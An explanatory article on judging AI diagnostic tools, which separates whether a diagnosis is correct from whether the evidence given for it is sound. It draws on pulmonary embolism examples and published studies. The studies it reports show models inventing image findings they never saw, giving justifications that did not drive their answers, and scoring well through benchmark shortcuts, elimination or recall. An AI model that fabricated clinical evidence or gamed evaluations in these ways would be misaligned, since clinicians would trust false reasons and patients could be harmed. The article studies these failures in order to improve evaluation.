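# Separating Diagnostic Accuracy from Evidence Quality When Evaluating AI Medical Decision Support

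## The diagnosis and the evidence offered for it

A clinical decision support system is software that advises a clinician on a diagnosis or treatment. Simple systems do things like alert the clinician that two drugs interact badly. The systems now built to attempt a full diagnosis are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. A doctor describes the patient to the model, which returns a diagnosis and supports it with symptoms, test results, a brief argument, and perhaps a citation of a guideline.

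Graders can score the diagnosis and the reasons separately. Diagnostic accuracy is how often the system's diagnosis matches the one graders take as correct. Evidence quality is how well the findings, reasoning and sources in the answer justify the diagnosis, whether or not it is right. A highly accurate system may still give a doctor irrelevant or made-up reasons.

Most symptoms fit several diseases, so clinicians draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and usually rank it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to produce a differential, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

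### A patient and her reference diagnosis

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman had a hip replacement ten days ago. She has suddenly become breathless, her left calf is swollen, and her chest radiograph is clear. Her doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that typically forms in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis, travels through the heart and lodges in an artery of the lungs. Major surgery raises the risk. *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), a summary for the public from the American College of Cardiology, describes timely diagnosis as difficult because breathlessness, chest pain and a rapid heartbeat also occur in many other conditions. Pneumonia is another possible diagnosis for her.

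Doctors handle this uncertainty by estimating how likely a clot is before they order a scan. One common tool is the Wells score, which appears in the full guideline, Creager's *2026 AHA/ACC/ACCP/ACEP/CHEST/SCAI/SHM/SIR/SVM/SVN Guideline* (2026). The score assigns 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg (swelling and tenderness), 3 if embolism is more likely than the other diagnoses, and 1.5 for surgery in the previous four weeks. If this woman's calf is tender as well as swollen, she has 7.5 points, and a score above 6 counts as high.

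The estimate determines the next test. Patients with a low or intermediate probability have a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a clot. A normal level makes an embolism unlikely and can spare the patient a scan. Patients with a high probability go straight to CT pulmonary angiography, a scan that shows the arteries of the lungs. So this woman has the scan without a D-dimer test, and the scan shows a clot.

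Pulmonary embolism is therefore her reference diagnosis, meaning the one graders treat as correct when they score a system's answer. A reference diagnosis can come from a later test, as hers does, from expert agreement, or from a published case report. Hers is about as certain as a reference diagnosis can be, since Creager's guideline accepts a positive CT scan as sufficient by itself. Other cases are less clear. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 468 simulated patients and acknowledged that a single reference diagnosis may not capture patients who have several illnesses or whose diagnosis stays uncertain. If this woman had also had pneumonia, a grader whose only reference diagnosis was embolism would have marked "pneumonia" wrong.

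### How a clinician uses the reasons

The doctor reading the system's advice doesn't have the reference diagnosis, because the advice is meant to help her decide what to do before the scan. She can't check the diagnosis directly, but she can check the reasons given for it. She can look up each finding in the chart, ask whether it points to embolism more than to pneumonia, and see whether the answer leaves out a finding that doesn't fit. If the reasons are sound, she has grounds to order the scan, and if one is false, she has reason to trust the others less.

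How much of this checking happens probably depends on when the advice arrives. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements: the system proposes an answer and the physician reviews it, the physician judges first and the system then adds suggestions, or the physician asks for help only when she wants it. A physician who has already formed a view can compare the system's reasons with her own, but one who sees the system's answer first still has to form her own view from the chart, in whatever time the ward allows.

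The FDA shares this concern, which it calls automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because no prompt appeared. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and flag what is unknown, such as missing input data. For the woman with the swollen calf, the output would state that there is no D-dimer result. The agency also doesn't regard software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Deciding what to do about sudden breathlessness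 after surgery is arguably that kind of decision, so her doctors may get little use from a well-written justification at the time they most need one.

### Three meanings of "evidence"

A justification usually mixes several kinds of material, all called evidence. Some of it is findings from the patient's case, such as the swollen calf, the date of the operation and the clear radiograph. Some is general medical knowledge, for example that surgery raises the risk of clots. Some is published sources, such as a guideline or a trial, named so that the reader can look them up. The FDA similarly distinguishes medical information about a patient from other medical information, which includes textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

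Each kind of evidence needs a different check. A reader verifies a finding against the chart and a citation by opening the source. General knowledge often comes with no source, so the reader has to know it already or look it up. An answer can also pass one check and fail another. "Surgery raises the risk of clots" is true, but it doesn't apply to a patient who hasn't had surgery.

In medicine, the phrase "quality of evidence" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with evidence quality in the sense used for AI advice. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how much confidence a body of research deserves, from high to very low. The American heart associations use their own letters for much the same purpose. Creager's guideline gives an A, the top level, to the recommendation that a positive CT scan is enough to diagnose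 embolism, and a B to its preference for CT over a nuclear scan of the lungs.

Those letters describe research on groups of patients. A doctor can't tell from them whether a particular answer justifies a diagnosis in a particular woman. A system could quote the level-A recommendation about positive scans to justify diagnosing an embolism in a woman who hasn't yet had a scan. That recommendation rests on strong research, but it is no evidence that she has an embolism. Her swollen calf is good evidence, even though it appears in no journal.

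### Grounding, support, completeness and faithfulness

Evidence quality has several components, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the next.

Grounding measures whether each cited finding appears in the information the system received or obtained. An answer that cites a raised D-dimer for this woman fails on grounding because nobody measured her D-dimer.

The cited findings support the stated diagnosis if, when true, they make it more likely than its rivals. Her breathlessness is in the chart, so an answer that cites it alone is grounded, but it gives embolism little support because breathlessness also fits pneumonia. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, stress that the same finding can favour one disease, favour a competitor or count against a third, so they assign each finding a role only in relation to a particular diagnosis. In their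 scheme, the calf finding would be supporting evidence for embolism, the operation would be background risk, and the clear radiograph would count against pneumonia.

A justification is complete if it gives the findings that matter, including those that count against the diagnosis. If an answer of "pneumonia" cites the patient's breathlessness and leaves out her clear radiograph, its justification contains no false statement but omits the fact a doctor would most want to see. This omission is harder to catch than an invented finding because the reader has to notice what is missing.

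A justification is faithful if the evidence it states is what influenced the system's answer. An answer might cite the swollen calf when the system would have diagnosed an embolism from the hip replacement and the breathlessness anyway. The calf would then support the diagnosis without having decided it. The review *Critique of impure reason* makes a related distinction between a medical model's reasoning outcome (its conclusion) and its reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that leads there). A written justification may not be a record of the model's reasoning behaviour, even though it looks like one.

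Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, imagine a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well on exams until a diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing. To look for the same weakness in language models, they took the concepts a model had cited out of the question and asked it again. Across six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. A clinician could not have found this by reading the answers, because the test requires running the model a second time.

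Terms are not used consistently, and "faithfulness" causes the most confusion. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions about company documents, uses it to mean that the evidence available to the model supports its claims, which is closer to grounding. Zhan and colleagues use it similarly when checking that their rewritten patient records contain nothing absent from the originals. A high "faithfulness" score may therefore give no information about what drove the answer.

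### Four outcomes

Suppose three systems advise on the woman with the hip replacement before her scan. The first diagnoses pulmonary embolism and cites the recent operation, the sudden breathlessness, the swollen calf and the clear radiograph, which makes pneumonia less likely. The second also diagnoses pulmonary embolism, but cites a raised D-dimer. The third diagnoses pneumonia and cites a shadow on the radiograph, although the radiograph is clear.

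A second patient has exactly the same findings, and the first system again diagnoses embolism for the same reasons. But her scan shows no clot. A negative scan is fairly strong grounds for ruling embolism out, since Creager's guideline reports that few such patients turn out to have a clot in the next three months, however likely one seemed beforehand. Her breathlessness has another cause, so the system's diagnosis is wrong even though it was well argued.

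| | The diagnosis matches the reference | The diagnosis does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence meets the standard** | Supported correct diagnosis: embolism in the first patient, citing her real findings | Supported wrong diagnosis: embolism in the second patient, citing the same real findings |
| **The evidence falls short** | Unsupported correct diagnosis: embolism in the first patient, citing a D-dimer that nobody measured | Unsupported wrong diagnosis: pneumonia in the first patient, citing a shadow on a clear radiograph |

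The scoring scale determines where the line between the rows falls. The table excludes faithfulness because nobody can judge it from a single answer.

Accuracy is the share of answers that fall in the left-hand column, whichever row they are in. Both answers in that column therefore earn full marks, although one relies on a test result that doesn't exist. The two answers in the top row are identical, and only the scan result differs between the cases, so no grader could fairly give them different marks for evidence.

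Both mixed cells occurred in the simulated consultations of Zhan and colleagues, where models had to ask for each piece of information. Some correct diagnoses came without the findings needed to justify them, and one model, DeepSeek-v3, often collected and presented the key findings in cases where it missed the reference diagnosis.

Even careful reasoning should fairly often lead to a wrong diagnosis that the evidence supports. According to the European figures in the American College of Cardiology's *2019 ESC Guidelines for the Diagnosis and Management of Acute PE* (2020), doctors can expect to confirm a pulmonary embolism in about 10% of patients with a low probability before testing, 30% with a moderate one and 65% with a high one. A system that answers "embolism" for 100 high-probability patients and cites their real findings each time would be right about 65 times and wrong about 35.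 A second system that gives the same answers but invents a raised D-dimer for every patient would also be right about 65 times.

The invented result might do little harm to those patients, because they would all be scanned anyway. It matters more for patients with a lower probability of a clot, because doctors use D-dimer to decide which of them need a scan. If the second system invented a normal result for a patient with an intermediate probability, and her doctor believed it, she might never get the scan that would have found her clot.

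## Why a diagnosis and its evidence come apart

When a system gives a correct diagnosis without supporting evidence, it has usually reached the answer through something other than the patient's findings. This can happen in several ways, and researchers have devised tests that block or expose most of them. A system with no faults can still give a wrong diagnosis that the evidence supports.

### Guessing from how common a disease is

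Suppose that in a bad winter, 70 of every 100 patients who come to a clinic with a fever and a cough have influenza. A program that always answers "influenza" is right for 70 of them without reading a chart. If a doctor asks for reasons, the program can list the patient's fever and cough. The patient does have both, but so do the other 99, so these symptoms don't help distinguish the 70 patients with influenza from the 30 without it.

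Doctors also consider how common a disease is, and their diagnoses would be less accurate if they didn't. But the patient's own findings should then raise or lower that initial estimate. A system that never makes this adjustment does well on any test made up mostly of typical patients but misdiagnoses patients with less common diseases.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models diagnose with hardly any findings. They used the NEJM benchmark, a standard test set that is named after the *New England Journal of Medicine* and pairs short case descriptions with medical images. They picked 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, then removed the image. This often left little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options.

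Random guessing would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 scored 37.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%, compared with 66.3% and 67.4% with them. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, even though refusing was the most sensible response.

So something in the text or the options raised GPT-5's score by nearly 18 percentage points. It could be how often each diagnosis is the answer, or memory of the questions, many of which are public. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also less informative about questions that a doctor could answer from the text. On 1,141 questions from a second benchmark, JAMA, GPT-5 lost under 4 points without the images. But clinicians had rated that benchmark as mostly solvable from the written case, so a correct answer there may have been well supported.

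### Eliminating the other options

Unlike a patient, a multiple-choice test gives a model a short list that includes the right answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. For the other 40, it can rule out all but two options, and it picks between those at random. It gets 20 of the 40 right, so it scores 80%, and a quarter of its correct answers are guesses.

In general, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and narrows each of the rest to *m* options, then on average

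accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and the guessed share of its correct answers is (1 − *k*)/*m* divided by that accuracy. Another model could also score 80% by knowing 75% of the answers and picking blindly among five options for the rest. Only one in sixteen of its correct answers would be a guess. Accuracy is the same for both, yet the model that narrows to two has four times as many lucky answers.

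Narrowing a list of possible diagnoses to two can take real medical knowledge. But if the model then picks one at random, its reading of the findings doesn't support that diagnosis over the other.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's score depends on having the right answer among the options. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

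If one of these questions described the woman with the hip replacement, the altered list might omit embolism and offer pneumonia, asthma, a heart attack and "none of the other answers". A model that diagnosed embolism from her findings would choose "none of the other answers", while a model that ruled out asthma and the heart attack and took the remaining disease would choose pneumonia.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. Out of 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

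The experiment dates from March and April 2025. Its results probably overstate how much the models guess, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires a model to reject every listed disease, which is harder than recognising the right one. For some of the questions that models got right before the change but wrong after it, their original reasoning may have been decent but not strong enough for the harder version.

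In their 175 image questions, Gu and colleagues replaced between one and four of the wrong options with diagnoses from unrelated questions. With the image present, this made the test easier, as expected, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% once all four had changed. Without the image, its score fell from 37.7% to 20%, exactly what random guessing would achieve. The original wrong options had apparently been helping it find the right one. Test writers choose wrong options that resemble the correct answer, and a model that has seen many such questions may learn which option in a familiar set tends to be correct.

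A smaller change gave a more direct sign that the models were answering by elimination. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown", four of the five models got more of the image-free questions right, GPT-5 by about 5 points. Although "Unknown" was arguably the honest answer without an image, the models mostly benefited from having one fewer disease to consider.

### Recalling a published case

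Many test cases come from journals and public websites, which also supply much of the text used to train language models. A model trained on a case report may be able to name the diagnosis from the first few details. The model then uses the findings only to identify the report, and the doctors who wrote the report did the reasoning from findings to diagnosis.

Recall is hard to prove or exclude because companies seldom publish their training data. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (Sussan, Brawley and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4V in July 2024 on 29 cases from a members-only collection, which makes them less likely to be in a model's training data. The researchers still couldn't rule out that GPT-4V had been trained on some of them.

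The best evidence is indirect. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that mentioning a test dataset's name significantly raised models' accuracy. The name contains no information about any patient, so the gain must come from something the models had learned about the dataset.

Asadi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 questions without their images in two ways. In one, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. In the other, they asked the question as though the image were there. GPT-5.1 did better on all three benchmarks with the second wording. The researchers hypothesize that this wording lets a model use hidden patterns in a benchmark that it does not use when deliberately guessing. Being told to guess might also make the model more cautious in general, which could explain part of the difference.

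Gu and colleagues found a similar effect when they shuffled the order of the options, which has no medical meaning. Without images, GPT-5's score dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%. The drop is ten questions out of 175, and o4-mini's score didn't change, so the effect may be partly noise.

One result, however, suggests that a model was not recalling published cases. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 cases from published reports in journals such as JAMA and The Lancet. They cut each report into single observations and showed these to a model one at a time, with ten candidate diagnoses to choose from. The smallest of their nine models, Qwen3-8B, nearly always answered before it had enough evidence and was right 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. If it had remembered the reports, it should have done far better. Larger models may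 retain more of their training data, though, so this result doesn't rule out recall in the other eight.

### A cue that happens to accompany the disease

A model can also learn a real pattern in its training data that has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A well-documented medical example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported programs that detected the disease on chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained programs the same way to find out what such programs learn.

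The 408 radiographs of infected patients came from figures in publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital. Radiographs usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter differed between the two sources. A program could therefore tell infected from uninfected patients by the lettering. The programs did well on new images from the same sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

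The researchers then made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a program's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

The researchers edited the radiographs to check the maps. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The program's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another test, the researchers moved an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where infected patients' shoulders tended to be, and the program's estimate rose again.

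A trial at a new hospital is the usual safeguard against this, but it reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. Patient positioning also varied in the Spanish images, so some of the programs' remaining accuracy may still have had nothing to do with the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the programs' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

These programs gave only a label, which was often correct, so a doctor would have had no reasoning to check. A language model with the same weakness could add a convincing sentence about hazy patches in both lungs.

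### Reasons written after the answer

A language model can produce its answer first and a justification afterwards. In one example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 answered a question without its image and, when asked to explain its choice, described visual features it couldn't have seen. Asking for the reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably prevent this. On about 100 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, and the researchers still found correct answers with invented image findings.

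Asadi and colleagues measured how often models describe images they haven't been given. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and put them to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without supplying any pictures. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions like those testers commonly use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

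The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images, 200 times for each kind. It diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal results or refused to answer, combined. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis, with an invented description of the mole.

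Models can also invent findings and still answer correctly. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing. That figure includes lucky guesses. For example, the questions in VQA-RAD, one of the six, all have yes-or-no answers, so guessing at random gets about half of them right. A model that scores 70% with the images would keep about 71% of its accuracy that way.

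The researchers also trained a small, text-only version of Qwen-2.5 on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen-2.5 came out a year before the benchmark, so the original model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The trained model had learned the patterns in the questions. It also wrote explanations, some of which the researchers couldn't tell from the benchmark's own.

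Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by discarding every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. When they compared three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

Luck accounts for part of this too. With five options per question, if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter throws out many sound questions. The 15.4% score is also below the 20% expected from guessing, possibly because the wording of the surviving questions points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

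A model that has been given an image may still misreport it. In November 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave ten models two back-pain cases in which the written history contradicted the scan (*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models tended to report image findings that fitted the history. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a doctor can't treat a model's description of a scan as independent evidence when the model has also read the notes.

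### When good evidence points to the wrong disease

Suppose a patient's findings make an embolism 80% likely and pneumonia 20% likely. The best possible reasoner would diagnose embolism in every such patient and be wrong about one in five. A reasoner that diagnosed embolism in a random 80% of these patients and pneumonia in the rest would be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

The same argument limits the expected accuracy on a whole test. Suppose the most likely diagnosis is 80% probable for half of the patients and 60% probable for the other half. A doctor or system reasoning only from the findings can then expect to score at most 70%. If a system scores 85% on a large test of this kind, it has probably used something besides the findings, such as a memory of the cases. High accuracy can therefore be a reason for suspicion, although in practice nobody knows the exact limit.

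Some patients have a disease without its usual signs. A woman with a pulmonary embolism who has a fever and a cough but no leg swelling looks like a patient with pneumonia. A system that weighs her findings carefully will probably get her diagnosis wrong, while one that diagnoses embolism in every patient will get it right.

In other patients the disease hasn't developed far enough to show. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough, flu-like symptoms and a temperature of 37.9°C, whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C and a radiograph shows pneumonia. At the first visit, the doctor may have missed a crackling sound in the lungs, or there may have been none to hear. The notes may not show which, since doctors don't always record what they considered.

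Sometimes a doctor has good reasons to delay the decisive test. Zwaan and Singh describe a 48-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a blocked bowel, discussed it with her and suggested trying a constipation medicine first to spare her the radiation of a CT scan. The medicine didn't work, so she came back the next day, and a scan showed that a hernia was blocking her bowel.

A panel of experts debated whether the first doctor had made an error. Most would have called the case a delayed diagnosis if a hernia had been likely from the start, because a blocked hernia needs rapid treatment. If a hernia had been very unlikely, waiting could count as good practice. So the verdict depends on how probable the hernia was on the first day, but by the time of the debate everyone knew the patient had one.

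Feng and colleagues tried to settle such questions in advance by marking the earliest point in each case at which the evidence rules out every candidate diagnosis except the correct one. They count a correct diagnosis before that point as premature, and a wrong diagnosis after it as an error of diagnosis but not of timing. Three language models placed the marks independently, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This removes the most doubtful cases but can't correct a mistake that all three models share.

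The reference diagnosis can also be wrong. In *Diagnosing Diagnosis Errors*, Schiff, Kim and colleagues gathered studies that compared diagnoses with a later, better check. In one, second opinions on 500 brain and spinal cord biopsies found errors in 214, or 43%. A review of 53 autopsy studies found that doctors had missed a major diagnosis in 23.5% of cases on average. These rates are probably higher than in everyday medicine, because doctors tend to ask for second opinions and autopsies in puzzling cases. But people who write difficult tests also tend to choose puzzling cases.

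Suppose the reference diagnoses come from doctors, who were wrong about 5 patients in 100. A system that diagnoses all 100 correctly scores 95%, though it may have excellent evidence for the five answers marked wrong, while a system that matches the doctors on every patient, including their five mistakes, scores 100%.

### Outcome bias

Graders could in principle give a well-argued wrong diagnosis full marks for its evidence, but psychologists have found that people struggle to make this kind of judgement once they know the outcome.

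Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop work. An operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead with it. The students rated this same decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

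Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The students gave equal ratings in nearly half of the pairs, partly because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and showed each person only one version. The gap in ratings was wider, with the physician's decision averaging 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most participants believed they ought to take the outcome into account, but even those who said they shouldn't rated the decision higher after a success.

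Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. According to Baron and Hershey, an evaluator often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and may then reasonably take a bad result as a hint that the decision-maker had reason for doubt. An evaluator who already has all the relevant information can learn nothing more about the decision from its result, which is why Baron and Hershey told their students the odds.

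Someone who grades a model's evidence is usually in that position, with the same case file that the model received. Neither experiment tested medical graders, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. But Zwaan and Singh warn of a similar effect in doctors who review possible diagnostic errors. This is hindsight bias, in which people who know the correct diagnosis overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A grader with hindsight bias misjudges the probabilities, while a grader with outcome bias marks the reasoning down even when the probabilities are given.

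### A faulty process and a wrong label

Researchers who study doctors' mistakes faced this problem long before language models existed. *Automated identification of diagnostic labelling errors in medicine* describes two approaches in the field. One is to look for lapses in the diagnostic process, such as a test that nobody ordered or a result that nobody followed up. The other is to check whether the final diagnosis (the "label") was right.

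A diagnosis can be correct when the evidence given for it is poor, or wrong when that evidence is good. *Guessing right*, a study of medical students working through simulated cases, found a faulty process behind 7% of their correct diagnoses. Some students, for example, lacked knowledge of how the disease works, and others connected the findings to it incorrectly. These are human examples of unsupported correct diagnoses. The rate was low even though each case left only about three plausible diseases after the medical history, so a pure guess would have had roughly a 30% chance of being right.

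Doctors can also reach a wrong diagnosis without any lapse. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors and sorted the causes into faults in the doctor's thinking, faults in the health system, and "no fault". The Hospitalist reports that only seven cases were purely no-fault. The other 93 averaged almost six contributing faults each.

Seven in 100 may be an underestimate. The reviewers knew that every case had ended in a wrong diagnosis, and knowing this tends to make people find faults. The cases also came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, which are more likely to pick up serious mistakes than reasonable judgements that turned out badly.

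Research on the diagnostic process covers more of a doctor's work than a typical test of a language model does. Schiff and colleagues divide diagnosis into seven stages, including access to care, the history, the examination, tests and follow-up. When a tester gives a model a finished case file, people have already done most of this work, and the model only makes the assessment. A missing scan is not the model's error, but the model can still fail to mention that the scan is missing.

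Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a "diagnostic error". *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists five definitions in wide use. One counts any diagnosis that later and more definitive information shows to be wrong. Another counts only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. The diagnosis of embolism in the woman whose scan showed no clot was an error under the first definition but not the second, because nothing in her chart before the scan would have led a careful reader to a different diagnosis.

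## Scoring the diagnosis

Even when graders agree on the reference diagnosis, they have to decide which answers match it. Doctors and language models write diagnoses in free text, so the right disease can appear under another name, in vaguer terms, or seventh in a list of ten. How graders treat such answers can change a system's measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Matching a single diagnosis

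Graders usually ask whether two phrases mean the same disease, because requiring identical wording would mark "CAD" wrong when the reference diagnosis is "coronary artery disease." They must also decide how specific an answer has to be. If the reference diagnosis is pneumonia caused by *Legionella* bacteria, "pneumonia" is true but incomplete.

In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) relied on physicians who had marked a diagnosis correct if it was close enough to the reference for the patient to get appropriate treatment safely. If the reference were *Legionella* pneumonia, "pneumonia" might not count as correct, since some common antibiotics for pneumonia don't work against *Legionella*.

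Graders can reasonably disagree about such cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 published cases that another team had already used, and got different results. They think the difference probably came from disagreement over how specific a diagnosis had to be.

Some researchers give partial credit for a diagnosis in the right family of diseases. *H-DDx* (2025) describes a method that converts each diagnosis to a code in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, and compares both the codes and the broader categories above them. In ICD-10, pulmonary embolism belongs to a group of lung circulation diseases, within the chapter on the circulatory system. Suppose a grader gives a third of a mark each for the correct chapter, group and code. For the woman with the hip replacement, "pneumonia"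 gets no marks because it is in the chapter on respiratory diseases, while "heart attack" gets a third of a mark for the right chapter.

"Deep vein thrombosis", a clot in the leg, also scores only a third, although such clots cause most pulmonary embolisms and doctors treat both conditions with much the same drugs. The classification can therefore place closely related diseases far apart.

The level at which graders compare diagnoses also affects measured accuracy. *Development and Evaluation of a GPT4-Based Orofacial Pain Clinical Decision Support System* used a classification of facial pain with three levels, from six broad categories down to the exact condition, so the same 100 answers could have three different accuracies. Broad categories can also hide serious mistakes. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that 13,172 distinct diagnoses from emergency departments collapsed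 into 2,152 ICD categories. One category, for fractures of the wrist and hand, contained 210 of these diagnoses, so a system could name the wrong bone in the wrong hand and still match.

### Scoring a ranked list

When a system gives a differential diagnosis, graders can score the first entry or the whole list. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first *k* entries, so it cannot fall as *k* grows. McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its top-1 accuracy was 29.2% and its top-10 accuracy was 59.1%.

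The Bond score, which W. F. Bond and colleagues developed to rate earlier diagnostic programs, measures how close a list of possible diagnoses comes to the reference diagnosis. A list scores 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, and 2 for something related but unlikely to help. The lowest score, 0 or 1 depending on the study, means nothing on the list is close.

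The position of the correct diagnosis in the list does not affect the score. In one case in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. OpenAI's o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularemia second and the correct infection third, and its list scored 5.

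Suppose the three systems that advised on the woman with the hip replacement each list three diagnoses. The second system now gives a broader answer, "venous thromboembolism", which covers both clots in the veins and clots that have travelled to the lungs.

| System | Ranked list | First entry must be exact | Exact or very close, anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack | Right | Right (Bond score 5) |
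| Second | Venous thromboembolism, pneumonia, heart failure | Wrong | Right (Bond score 4) |
| Third | Pneumonia, heart attack, pulmonary embolism | Wrong | Right (Bond score 5) |
| **Accuracy** | | **33%** | **100%** |

The third system's list has a higher Bond score than the second's, although a doctor who followed its first suggestion would treat the wrong disease.

### The o1 models against physicians

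*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. The models date from late 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

In the first experiment, o1-preview produced differentials for 143 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere in the list in 78.3%. When the researchers also counted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure for the same lists rose to 97.9%.

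The researchers also checked whether the model might have been recalling published reports. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment that attracted the most attention used the records of 76 real patients who were admitted to a Boston hospital from its emergency department. The o1 model, GPT-4o and two attending (fully qualified) physicians each wrote up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, they mostly said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5 on the Bond scale.

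| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
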